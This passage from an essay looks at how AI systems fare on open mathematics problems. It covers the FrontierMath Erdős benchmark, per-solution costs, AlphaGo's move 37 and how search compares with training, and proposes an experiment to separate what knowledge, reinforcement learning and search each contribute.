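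### How often the search fails

Announcements of successes leave out the failures. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a fairer test of 68 significant Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean within a fixed budget.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five systems with a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). If every attempt used the full budget, the 68 attempts would cost $20,400, or about $10,000 per solution. OpenAI gave a much lower estimate for ten results it announced in August, roughly $2,000 for finding all ten, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That estimate appears to leave out attempts on problems the model did not solve.

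The low success rate fits Gwern's view that finding new ideas takes a lot of resources. It is weaker evidence against Hinton's view, because solving an open problem takes much more than an analogy. A model might quickly find a connection between two fields and then use up its whole budget on a proof that doesn't work.

Human prompting can also matter without revealing any mathematics. The two enthusiasts who worked on Problem 333 found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they led it to believe that the problem was easier. This affected how hard it searched without giving it a link between fields.

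### Move 37

Hinton told Sana that AlphaGo's move 37 had already shown creativity within a limited domain. But the move was not an analogy between two subjects, and AlphaGo had a source of information that next-token prediction lacks.

Hinton describes that source later in the same interview. AlphaGo first judges a position without looking ahead, then plays out possible continuations to judge it more accurately. Training adjusts the first judgement to agree with the second. By playing against itself, AlphaGo can produce as many new positions as it needs, and the rules of Go determine who wins. Hinton says this gave AlphaGo much more training data than human games could, and that language models will have to start correcting their intuitions in a similar way.

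His own explanation of move 37 therefore relies on search and feedback, not on compressing what people already know. Much of the recent mathematics may also rely on search and feedback, since a proof either works or fails, as a game of Go is won or lost. The three cases depend on different combinations of knowledge, training, search and human help.

| Possible source | Unit-distance proof | ART | Move 37 |
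|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge from people | Existing number theory | Knowledge of CRISPR and known enzymes | Human games |
| Reinforcement learning | Contribution unknown | Contribution unknown | Self-play |
| Search | Long written reasoning | About 950 agents for 21 hours | Possible continuations of the game |
| Human direction | Choice of problem | Initial instructions, and possibly earlier research | Rules of the game |

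Researchers could separate the first three sources by testing two versions of a model, one trained only to predict text and one also trained with reinforcement learning, on a problem that was still unsolved when both finished training. They would run each version many times and record when it first mentioned the field that later supplied the solution. If the first version often named that field within a few sentences, the link was probably already in its weights. If only the second version did so, reinforcement learning had probably contributed. If both named it only after trying many other fields, their success would be due mostly to the search.
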